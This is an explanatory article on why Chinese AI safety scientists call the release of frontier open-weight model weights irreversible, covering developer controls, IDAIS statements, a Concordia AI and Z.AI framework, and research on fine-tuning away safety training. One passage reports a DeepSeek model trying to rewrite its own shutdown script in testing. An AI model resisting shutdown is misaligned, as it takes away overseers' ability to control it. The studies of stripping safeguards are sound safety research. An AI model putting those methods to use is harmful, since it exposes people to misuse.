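# Why Chinese AI safety scientists say the release of frontier model weights cannot be undone

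## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the whole working model, so when a company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them has the model itself. Most of the strongest models released this way are Chinese. Some Chinese AI safety scientists, including signatories of the joint statements that the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have issued since 2023, want limits on these releases. They argue that nobody can take back the weights of a very capable model once they are public, and that developers should therefore test some models before release, release them in stages or withhold them. These scientists do not speak for all Chinese researchers, and their proposals differ.

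### What is in the files, and what people do with them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Kimi, GPT and Claude, is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, the model takes in vast amounts of text, and an algorithm turns billions or trillions of dials until the model predicts text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), weights represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and so largely determine what the model produces in response to a given input.

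Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), writes in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* that developers cannot run a model of this size on their own devices. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars.

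That barrier is lower than it looks, because people can use a model without owning the machine it runs on. Anyone with a cloud account can rent computers, and hosting companies download the files and sell access to the model. The independent tester Artificial Analysis compares open-weight models in its Korean-language *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*. It lists more than a dozen companies besides Moonshot that serve Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. The comparison also includes a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which is about a hundredth of Kimi's size and fits on a well-equipped desktop computer.

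A person who has the files can look inside the model as well as run it. Researchers who study how models arrive at their answers need the weights, since a chat window shows only the output. Anyone with the files can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, and a language community might fine-tune one to work better in a language that the developer neglected. Someone else might use the same technique to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

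Finally, the holder of the files can pass them on, altered or not. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models, jointly produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It warns that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards (its trained refusals and other measures against harmful use) and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download. Ordinary users' skills are therefore a poor guide to which models they can obtain.

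### Open-weight, open-source and closed

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Companies, politicians and journalists often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use and change it largely as they like. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and training code as well as the weights, but most developers don't publish the data or the code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users of an open-weight model may therefore not know what is in it.

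Licences differ too. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything, while Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. These differences matter less for danger than for scientific openness. A missing dataset makes a model harder to study and impossible to rebuild from scratch, but it does not prevent anyone from running or retraining it.

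A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, so other people can use it only through the developer's service. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access that begins with models no outsider can use. Then come models that people reach through an app, those that customers' own programs can query through an application programming interface (API), and those that customers may fine-tune on the developer's machines. The developer keeps the weights in all these cases. Next are downloadable weights, and the scale ends with the release of weights, data and code together, without restrictions.

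The dispute concerns only frontier models, which are a small part of the open side of that scale. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are at or near the best that exist at the time. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in areas where capability brings risk, and say they want to avoid creating friction for the rest of the open ecosystem. The frontier moves as new models are released, so a model at the frontier today will not stay there for long.

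### What a developer controls while the weights stay at home

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer runs or supervises. From this one fact come several powers:

- The developer can refuse users. It can check who they are, admit only a chosen group, limit how much they use the model and close their accounts. When Anthropic found that its Mythos model could uncover old flaws in widely used software, it gave access only to organisations it trusted, as Webster recounts, and later made a less capable version for the public.
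- It can monitor use, notice patterns of abuse and trace them to an account.
- It can put filters around the model that check what goes in and what comes out, and it can mark the output as machine-made. According to ChinaTechNews, in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), testers at Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with filters active.
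- It can patch the model. A correction on the developer's servers reaches every user at once.
- It can withdraw the model, either by going back to an earlier version or by switching the service off.

After a model's weights are published, whoever runs a copy controls it. A hosting company may filter and monitor its customers' use, but a person running the model on private machines has no such oversight. The original developer can still publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Copies keep the behavior the developer trained into the model, including its refusals, until someone trains it out.

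Keeping a model's weights closed also has weaknesses. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models, and that a provider sees little of what its customers do with the answers. The provider's controls also depend on the weights staying secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

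Offering a model as a service and publishing its weights are separate decisions. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to subscribers on July 17, 2026 and promised to publish the weights ten days later, so K3 was a closed model during those ten days. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* describes a DeepSeek policy of December 3, 2026 that requires another approval before the company can publish the weights of a model it has cleared for its hosted service.

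### Why China matters here

In the November 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the four highest-scoring open-weight models were all Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. An American model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, came fifth. Amazon released a stronger American model, Ergo, on December 1, but Kimi K3.1 Pro kept the lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026). A decision in China to publish or withhold a model's weights therefore affects developers nearly everywhere.

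Chinese companies have their own reasons for publishing weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues trace the practice to 2022 and 2023, when Chinese laboratories faced new American controls on advanced chips and built many of their first models on Meta's Llama. Chips are still scarce, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company that publishes its weights can use the computers of every firm that chooses to host them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it didn't have enough computers to meet demand. The attention from publishing also helps young companies find investors and staff.

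These reasons matter less to some firms. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and can serve its own customers, kept the strongest model of its Qwen 3.6 series closed. Webster thinks the motive was commercial. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models, while seeking a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from them.

The Chinese state encourages openness in AI and also demands security. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the same speech, he said AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". He also asked for constant refinement of "measures to forestall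 loss of control".

Some newspapers took the speech as an endorsement of open-weight models, relying heavily on the phrase "open source and openness". Both Colville and Webster trace the phrase to China's national AI plan of 2017, which predates today's language models and used it for the sharing of technology in general. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip design. Colville concludes that the phrase is vague enough to let the government rule out open releases of frontier models if it wishes. Webster finds in the rest of the speech an old official formula that gives development and security equal weight, and he judges that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. He also notes that Mandarin generally has one word for both "safety" and "security". In any Chinese text on this subject, an official who calls for it may be thinking of hackers,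 accidents or an AI system that escapes control, and the English translation will not always show which.

The government's actions before and after the speech fit this reading. Nine days before it, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks about export limits between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but that transferring the technology itself or installing it on servers abroad would face greater oversight. The same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed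 registration to release models openly. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them. The July talks reportedly aimed to protect national security and keep hold of advanced technology. The scientists who warn about irreversible release worry instead about what anyone, Chinese or foreign, might do with a dangerous model, but both concerns are about handing over the files.

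### What openness gives, and the question it leaves

Publishing a model's weights has benefits that any case for withholding them must address. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and universities and small companies that could never afford that can build on a published one. Independent researchers can examine the model for flaws and check the developer's claims, though they may miss problems. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own premises, without sending confidential records to another company's servers. Businesses save money, which is much of the reason for the popularity that Axios described. Because several hosts can offer the same model, users depend less on a handful of firms, and no single supplier can cut them off. Tse and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, add that defenders against cyberattacks can adapt an open model to their own systems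 and respond faster with it.

Bengio and colleagues accept these benefits and write that, for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", they may outweigh the added risk of release. That condition leaves open when, if ever, a model is too capable to publish, because it doesn't specify where danger begins, how a developer could recognise it before release, or how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits.

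## What have Chinese AI safety scientists said about irreversible release?

At the fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, scientists from China and other countries signed a statement recommending that the release of some AI models be delayed until testers had examined them. They added that delay matters most for frontier open-weight releases, "which are irreversible". The signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's most prominent computer scientists. Earlier IDAIS statements had covered related issues without making this claim directly. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI also said, at greater length, that such releases are irreversible, in their joint framework for open-weight models.

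### Five meetings since 2023

Four scientists started IDAIS, and two of them, Yao and Zhang, are Chinese. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two founders are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, also a Turing Award winner and the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

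At each meeting, the participants talk for two to four days and produce a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The first meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The website dates the meeting to 31 October, the day the statement came out.

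| Meeting | Date | Main subject | Reference to open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Joint action on regulation and safety research | Registration of open-source copies |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | None |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | None |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | None in the organisers' summary |
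| London | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Open-weight release is irreversible |

People from industry sign alongside academics. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice. Policy specialists also take part, including Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, a former diplomat.

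The meetings also give the scientists access to the Chinese government. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, but this is weak evidence of any effect on policy.

### Open models in the statements of 2023 to 2025

The Oxford signatories mentioned open models once. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley. They said this would let governments see risks as they emerged. They took it for granted that copies would circulate and wanted the authorities to know about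 them, though a register of who holds copies cannot be used to recall them.

Another of their recommendations is harder to reconcile with open release. If an AI system crosses a red line, they wrote, its operators must shut it down at once, "including all copies", and governments should cooperate to create and preserve the capacity to do this. The developer of a closed model can mostly do so by switching off its own service, but shutting down an open-weight model would require finding every machine that runs or stores a copy. The signatories did not draw that conclusion in the statement, but a government that must be able to stop every copy of a system has an obvious reason to object when a developer gives copies to anyone who asks.

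The Chinese version contains the same demand, but one passage is firmer. To obtain regulators' approval, developers must prove that their most advanced systems will not cross the red lines, whereas the English version says they should demonstrate this "to regulators' satisfaction". Besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the Chinese signatories at Oxford included Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

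Five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants in Beijing listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. They did not mention open weights or open source. Their most relevant proposal was that registration should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Publishing the weights is the most complete form of distribution, so a government could presumably use such a lever to block a release. The lever would also cover a closed model sold as a service, and the signatories did not distinguish between the two cases. Still, by signing the statement, Zhang Peng, the head of a company that now publishes frontier weights, backed the idea that governments should be able to stop some models from spreading.

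The Beijing participants also wanted to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading while letting people everywhere share in the benefits of AI. These two aims conflict for open weights, because a download that gives a university access also gives it to everyone else. The statement contains no rule for choosing between them.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, does not mention open weights either. Its signatories asked developers of models above certain capability thresholds to submit a safety case before deployment, meaning a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. They also asked for monitoring after deployment, and for automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions it was designed for. A developer can do these things reliably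 on its own servers, but the signatories did not discuss what would replace them once someone else had downloaded the model.

The 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception, and participants pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. According to the organisers' summary, they called for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after deployment, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. Open weights do not appear in the summary.

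IDAIS signatories first warned explicitly about irreversible release in the London statement. From the start in 2023, they had asked for powers that are hard to exercise over published weights, such as the power to shut down every copy.

### The London sentence

The London participants considered cyberattacks the most urgent risk because they expected people with few resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They recommended that governments and developers jointly set levels of hacking capability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. They wrote that a legal agreement should make this binding, since voluntary promises alone would not be enough. The delays "are not necessarily permanent", and they leave time to assess risks and fix problems. They "are particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible".

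The signatories gave no argument or evidence that release is irreversible. They treated this as a known fact and used it to argue that a company planning to publish a model's weights must look for problems and fix them beforehand. Their sentence covers only frontier open-weight releases and appears in a passage about models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

In May 2026, Zhang's institute posted an official Chinese translation alongside the English original in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* ("Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang: Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society", 2026). Where the English has "irreversible" for frontier open-weight models, the Chinese has 一经发布便无法召回, "impossible to recall once released". Chinese carmakers use the same verb, *zhaohui*, for recalling defective cars.

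The two versions make the same practical point, but the English describes a release that nobody can reverse, while the Chinese describes a model that nobody can call back. The Chinese wording is narrower and easier to defend, because "irreversible" might suggest that the consequences of a release are also beyond repair, which does not follow. If a published model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital computers, the developer cannot retrieve it, but hospitals can still fix the flaws it exploits. The London signatories clearly believed in that kind of defence, since they put protecting critical infrastructure first among their priorities for cyberattacks.

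"Recall" may simply have been a translator's choice, however, because the translation departs from the original in other places too. The English statement closes with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A change in vocabulary since 2023 looks more deliberate. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement refers to open-source (*kaiyuan*) copies, while the London text uses the more exact term "open weights" (*kaifang quanzhong*).

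In the part of the statement on biology, the London participants described the safeguards built into current models, "particularly for open-weight models", as fragile and often bypassed. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of frontier open-weight models, but admitted that this could only slow its spread and would not be a lasting solution alone. These passages would set open-weight models apart as the harder case even if the statement had not mentioned irreversibility.

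Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang, alongside Bengio, Russell and numerous other researchers. The sentence on irreversibility can safely be attributed to these two. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying signed some of the earlier statements, but the claim first appeared in 2026, so those signatures do not commit them to it.

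Two leading Chinese scientists share this argument with foreign colleagues. Bengio and Russell signed the same statement, and the original text is in English. The Chinese scientists' endorsement carries some weight in China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but the argument is not distinctively Chinese.

### Concordia AI and Z.AI

In April 2024, two years before the London meeting, Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded and runs, published a report in Chinese on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build their products. It later held a workshop in Singapore on AI risk management with the AI Verify Foundation. In its summary, Concordia AI wrote that reducing the risks of open-weight models "remains an open problem". One approach it mentioned was finding ways to prevent people from fine-tuning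 a model for malicious purposes.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 is the most detailed Chinese text on the subject in this record. Its contributors included Tse, Oskar Galeev, Weibing Wang, Yuan Cheng and Liang Fang from Concordia AI, and Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang from Z.AI. They drew on discussions at two workshops that Concordia AI co-hosted that year, in Paris and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The framework accompanies a general one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many procedures in the general framework depend on the developer still being able to limit access to a model, watch how people use it and withdraw it. The contributors reviewed these procedures to find those that stop working after the weights are public.

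Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any later time, but "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". They regard this asymmetry as one of the defining features of risk management for open models. A company that delays unnecessarily can still publish, though users will have gone without the model in the meantime, whereas nobody can correct a release that turns out to be a mistake. The asymmetry alone does not settle what a company should do, because waiting may have serious drawbacks and the danger may be small. Tse and colleagues accept this and ask developers to weigh the added risk of each release against its added benefit.

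Elsewhere in the framework, they describe release more cautiously as "difficult or impossible to reverse". They also write that if a model proves too dangerous after publication, the wider ecosystem has to respond, including the platforms that host models and the developers who build on them, because nobody can withdraw the model.

The authors leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely than a closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, and they keep it among the red lines they adopt from the general framework. The London signatories take loss of control seriously as a future danger, but their sentence about irreversible releases concerns cyberattacks. In both texts, the case for caution over open weights rests mainly on what people might do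 with a model, so any argument that a published model might escape human control needs other support.

Z.AI, which took part in the framework, publishes the weights of its GLM models, so it has an interest in rules that let careful publication continue. The framework presents the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. But Z.AI gains little by admitting that it cannot take back the models it releases, so its agreement on that point is more telling than its favourable account of its own release.

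### Joint statements and personal views

Nearly everything in this record is joint work. A signature on a consensus statement shows that a scientist accepts the text, but not who proposed a sentence or which signatories consider it important. For example, in remarks that accompanied the Oxford statement, quoted by CHAI, Zhang Ya-Qin called for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao called for the world to work together. Neither mentioned open models. The remarks closest to the later argument came from the two Western founders. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system, and Russell added that developers who cannot do so should not build or deploy it.

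Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan also co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper in *Science*, with many foreign colleagues. The paper shows that their concern about extreme risks extends beyond the IDAIS meetings. Like the London text, however, it is not a personal statement on open weights.

Concordia AI held a safety forum in July 2026 at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists open weights as one of the forum's three main topics, along with self-improving AI systems and global governance. The speakers included Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. We can't tell from their participation whether either of them would withhold a model.

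Zeng Yi signed the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, so he has supported the registration of open-source copies and government powers over the distribution of dangerous models. Neither position is a claim that release is irreversible. Fu Ying signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements and has also defended open models in public, so signing does not necessarily mean opposing open release.

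### No call for a general ban

None of these scientists and organisations asks in these texts for a general ban on open-weight models. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register open copies, and the London signatories wrote of delays that might end. The London group also encouraged developers to publish open-source tools for filtering dangerous material out of training data. Tse and colleagues begin with the benefits of openness and recommend full publication where the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify the model. They propose restricted or staged release for riskier models, and would suspend publication only when a model crosses a red line. In their view, developers should often ask which release channel is appropriate rather than whether to release the model at all.

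For the most dangerous models, though, the London recommendations come close to an indefinite ban on releasing weights. The signatories want developers to verify the identity of people who use models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities. They also want to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, until society has better defences. Because no developer can check the identity of everyone who copies a file, a developer who followed this advice would have to keep such a model closed or remove the dangerous capabilities before publishing it. The signatories did not say this explicitly, and they set no date by which the defences should be ready.

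The signatories also made no distinction between Chinese and foreign users. The London statement assigns particular responsibility to the United States and China, and it warns of danger from criminals, terrorists and lone individuals wherever they live. Unlike Beijing's proposed export controls, a rule based on the signatories' reasoning would apply equally to downloads in China and abroad.

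## Why can published weights not be recalled?

The London signatories called open-weight releases irreversible without explaining why. Concordia AI and Z.AI give most of the reasons in their framework, though they rely heavily on research from outside China. After a release, the developer cannot reach the copies on other people's machines or see who is using them. People who already have the model may ignore a corrected version. Users can also train away the model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to people who could not have made it themselves.

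### Copies the developer can neither reach nor see

Weights are ordinary computer files, and every copy works as well as the original. The files of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). If Moonshot deleted its download page, new users would have to look for the files elsewhere, but anyone who already had them could keep using them.

The number of copies can be very large. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gets more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. This is not a count of users, because one company may download the same files many times. OpenAI cannot count the users, because a copy on a private machine does not send it any data.

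Tse and colleagues point out that a developer may therefore never learn that someone has retrained its model for crime. They recommend watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed models and altered versions that people post publicly, but admit that this would still leave some misuse undetected.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, reached a similar view in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that the controls a closed developer keeps are "lost permanently" when the weights are released.

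### The same flaw in a closed and an open model

Suppose two companies release equally capable models, one closed and one open-weight. A month later, a researcher discovers that both reliably help users break into hospital networks, which neither company had noticed in testing.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who has used the flaw | The developer searches its records for similar requests | Hosting companies may have records, but private users leave none |
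| Limit the damage at once | The developer blocks accounts, adds a filter or switches the model off | The developer asks hosts to filter requests and sites to delete the files, while private copies keep running |
| Correct the model | A new version replaces the old one for every user | Users choose whether to install the new version |
| Respond if the correction fails | The developer goes back to an earlier model | The developer warns hospitals, which must protect themselves |

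Both companies are too late to prevent harm done in the first month. After that, the closed developer can stop most further use of the flaw, but the open developer needs other people's cooperation to do so.

It is also harder to get users to update a model than ordinary software. Users have good reason to fix a web browser flaw that endangers them, but a model that helps with break-ins endangers other people, and users who want that help have good reason to keep the old version. Even well-meaning users may be slow to update. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications can be built on a few base models, so one uncorrected flaw may cause failures in all of them until each application's developer adopts the update.

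In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn.

A government can use the same controls. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government issued a directive that arose partly from a disagreement over a perceived security flaw, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and that they returned on July 1. Anthropic could obey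 the order and later restore the models. Had the weights been public, the government could have ordered American hosts to stop serving the models, but it could not have deleted copies stored in other countries.

### How easily safeguards come off

A person running a private copy of a model can leave out the developer's filters. Tse and colleagues conclude that the model's safety training is then the only protection left, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives when someone trains the model further. Researchers have tested this since 2023 and found that the safety training generally does not survive.

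In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could retrain through a paid service. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of forbidden use and had another model, GPT-4, score the answers. A very small amount of further training removed most of the safeguards from both models, at a cost of less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on harmless material also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a business might damage them accidentally.

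A closed model failed in the study too, so the vulnerability is not limited to open weights. But OpenAI, which Qi and colleagues told about their results before publishing them, could tighten its retraining service or close it. Meta could not restrict the retraining of Llama 2 in this way, because people were doing it on their own machines.

Chinese researchers soon reported similar results. *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (Yi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft on two sizes each of Llama 2 and Baichuan2, a Chinese open-weight model. In their most effective trial on the smaller Llama 2, the model went from answering under 1% of the harmful requests in one standard test to answering about 98%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed,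 so the altered model was still useful. Yi and colleagues explain that safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the harmful knowledge in place, so further training can bring it out again.

The two studies differ on whether training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In Yi and colleagues' tests, training on harmless material made little difference to how often Llama 2 complied with harmful requests. There is therefore stronger evidence that people can remove safeguards on purpose than that they often do so by mistake.

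These models were small by today's standards, and developers have since tried to build safeguards that last. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, inventors of new defences often report that these withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. But when other teams attacked the defences, even the best failed after several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Some defences also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Casper and colleagues add that even a defence that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. They think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more burdensome.

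Users hardly need to alter some recent models to get past their safeguards. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026, the models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

Removing safeguards does not give a model new knowledge, so a model with little knowledge of how to make weapons will still have little afterwards. The danger therefore grows with the model's abilities, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what models can do with and without safeguards is wider for larger models. For the same reason, filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable than training a model to refuse, although a user can still give the model a textbook.

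### From one altered copy to many users

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs, suggests that most users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, so the skill and equipment this requires do less to limit the danger. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the firm found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other people had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers.

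Only 24% of the people who altered the models also redistributed models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the makers and redistributors coordinated. Makers can delete the version they uploaded, but the repackaged copies remain under other accounts and on other sites, so makers cannot recall their models any more than the company whose model they altered can.

The survey counts repositories (the pages from which people download models), and some of these may hold identical weights. It also provides little evidence about frontier models, since the makers favoured models small enough to run on a laptop. A compressed copy of a small model is much easier to share than 1.56 terabytes. Still, frontier models can spread the same way through companies that host them.

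Such copies also cross borders, which limits what any one government can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda from an international scientific meeting, warns that model risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". It includes research on tracing harmful models and their actions after release, on the grounds that prevention alone will not be enough.

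### Usage rules that fade with each new version

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, which at least gives honest users and hosting sites a rule to follow, but most do not. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the 500 leading models have permissive licences. Standard permissive licences such as MIT and Apache cannot restrict what a model is used for. About a fifth of the 500 come with rules on acceptable use, either in a custom licence or a separate policy.

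Rules against harmful use tend to disappear as people adapt a model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories as of October 2025. A group at Peking University led the team, most of whom work at Chinese universities. They reconstructed about a million links between models and the versions people had made from them by fine-tuning, merging or compressing. They started from 1,916 models with restrictions on harmful use and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of adaptation.

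The share of descendants that still showed any such restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so only about a fifth would still show one after three steps. Xu and colleagues also found that by the seventh step, an outsider could tell from public records which terms applied for only 9% of models. This happens because a new version inherits its abilities from the weights, but its maker has to write the restrictions out again, and many makers don't.

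Xu and colleagues compared this with a large library of Python software, where packages list the other packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. Licence restrictions weakened there too over the first two steps but then levelled off, so openness alone does not explain the loss. Hosting sites could repair some of it. In a simulation where every model was required to declare its terms, and three-quarters of the models with missing terms complied, records failed after about twenty steps on average instead of seven.

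Missing licence terms are a weaker argument about danger than the rest of the case. Xu and colleagues note that the legal obligations may survive even when nobody can find them. A criminal would ignore even a clear licence. The missing terms mainly affect people who want to obey the rules and authorities who want to hold someone responsible.

### Why irreversibility changes the decision

Companies release many products that might turn out to be dangerous, and they often learn about problems from their customers. This works when the company can withdraw the product. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how withdrawal being impossible changes the situation.

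Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 100, and that a trial period with limited access reduces that benefit by 10 because of the delay. There is a 2% chance that the model has a serious danger nobody has noticed. If the danger is discovered after the weights are published, the loss is 2,000. If it is discovered while the developer can still withdraw access, the loss is 100, from harm done before the withdrawal.

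| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 100 − (2% × 2,000) | 60 |
| Staged release | 100 − 10 − (2% × 100) | 88 |

Staged release is worth much more, even though there is a 98% chance that the model is harmless and the delay is wasted. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of danger is 10 divided by 1,900, or about 0.5%. Below that, the developer should publish at once. At 0.2%, for example, immediate release is worth 96 and staged release 89.8.

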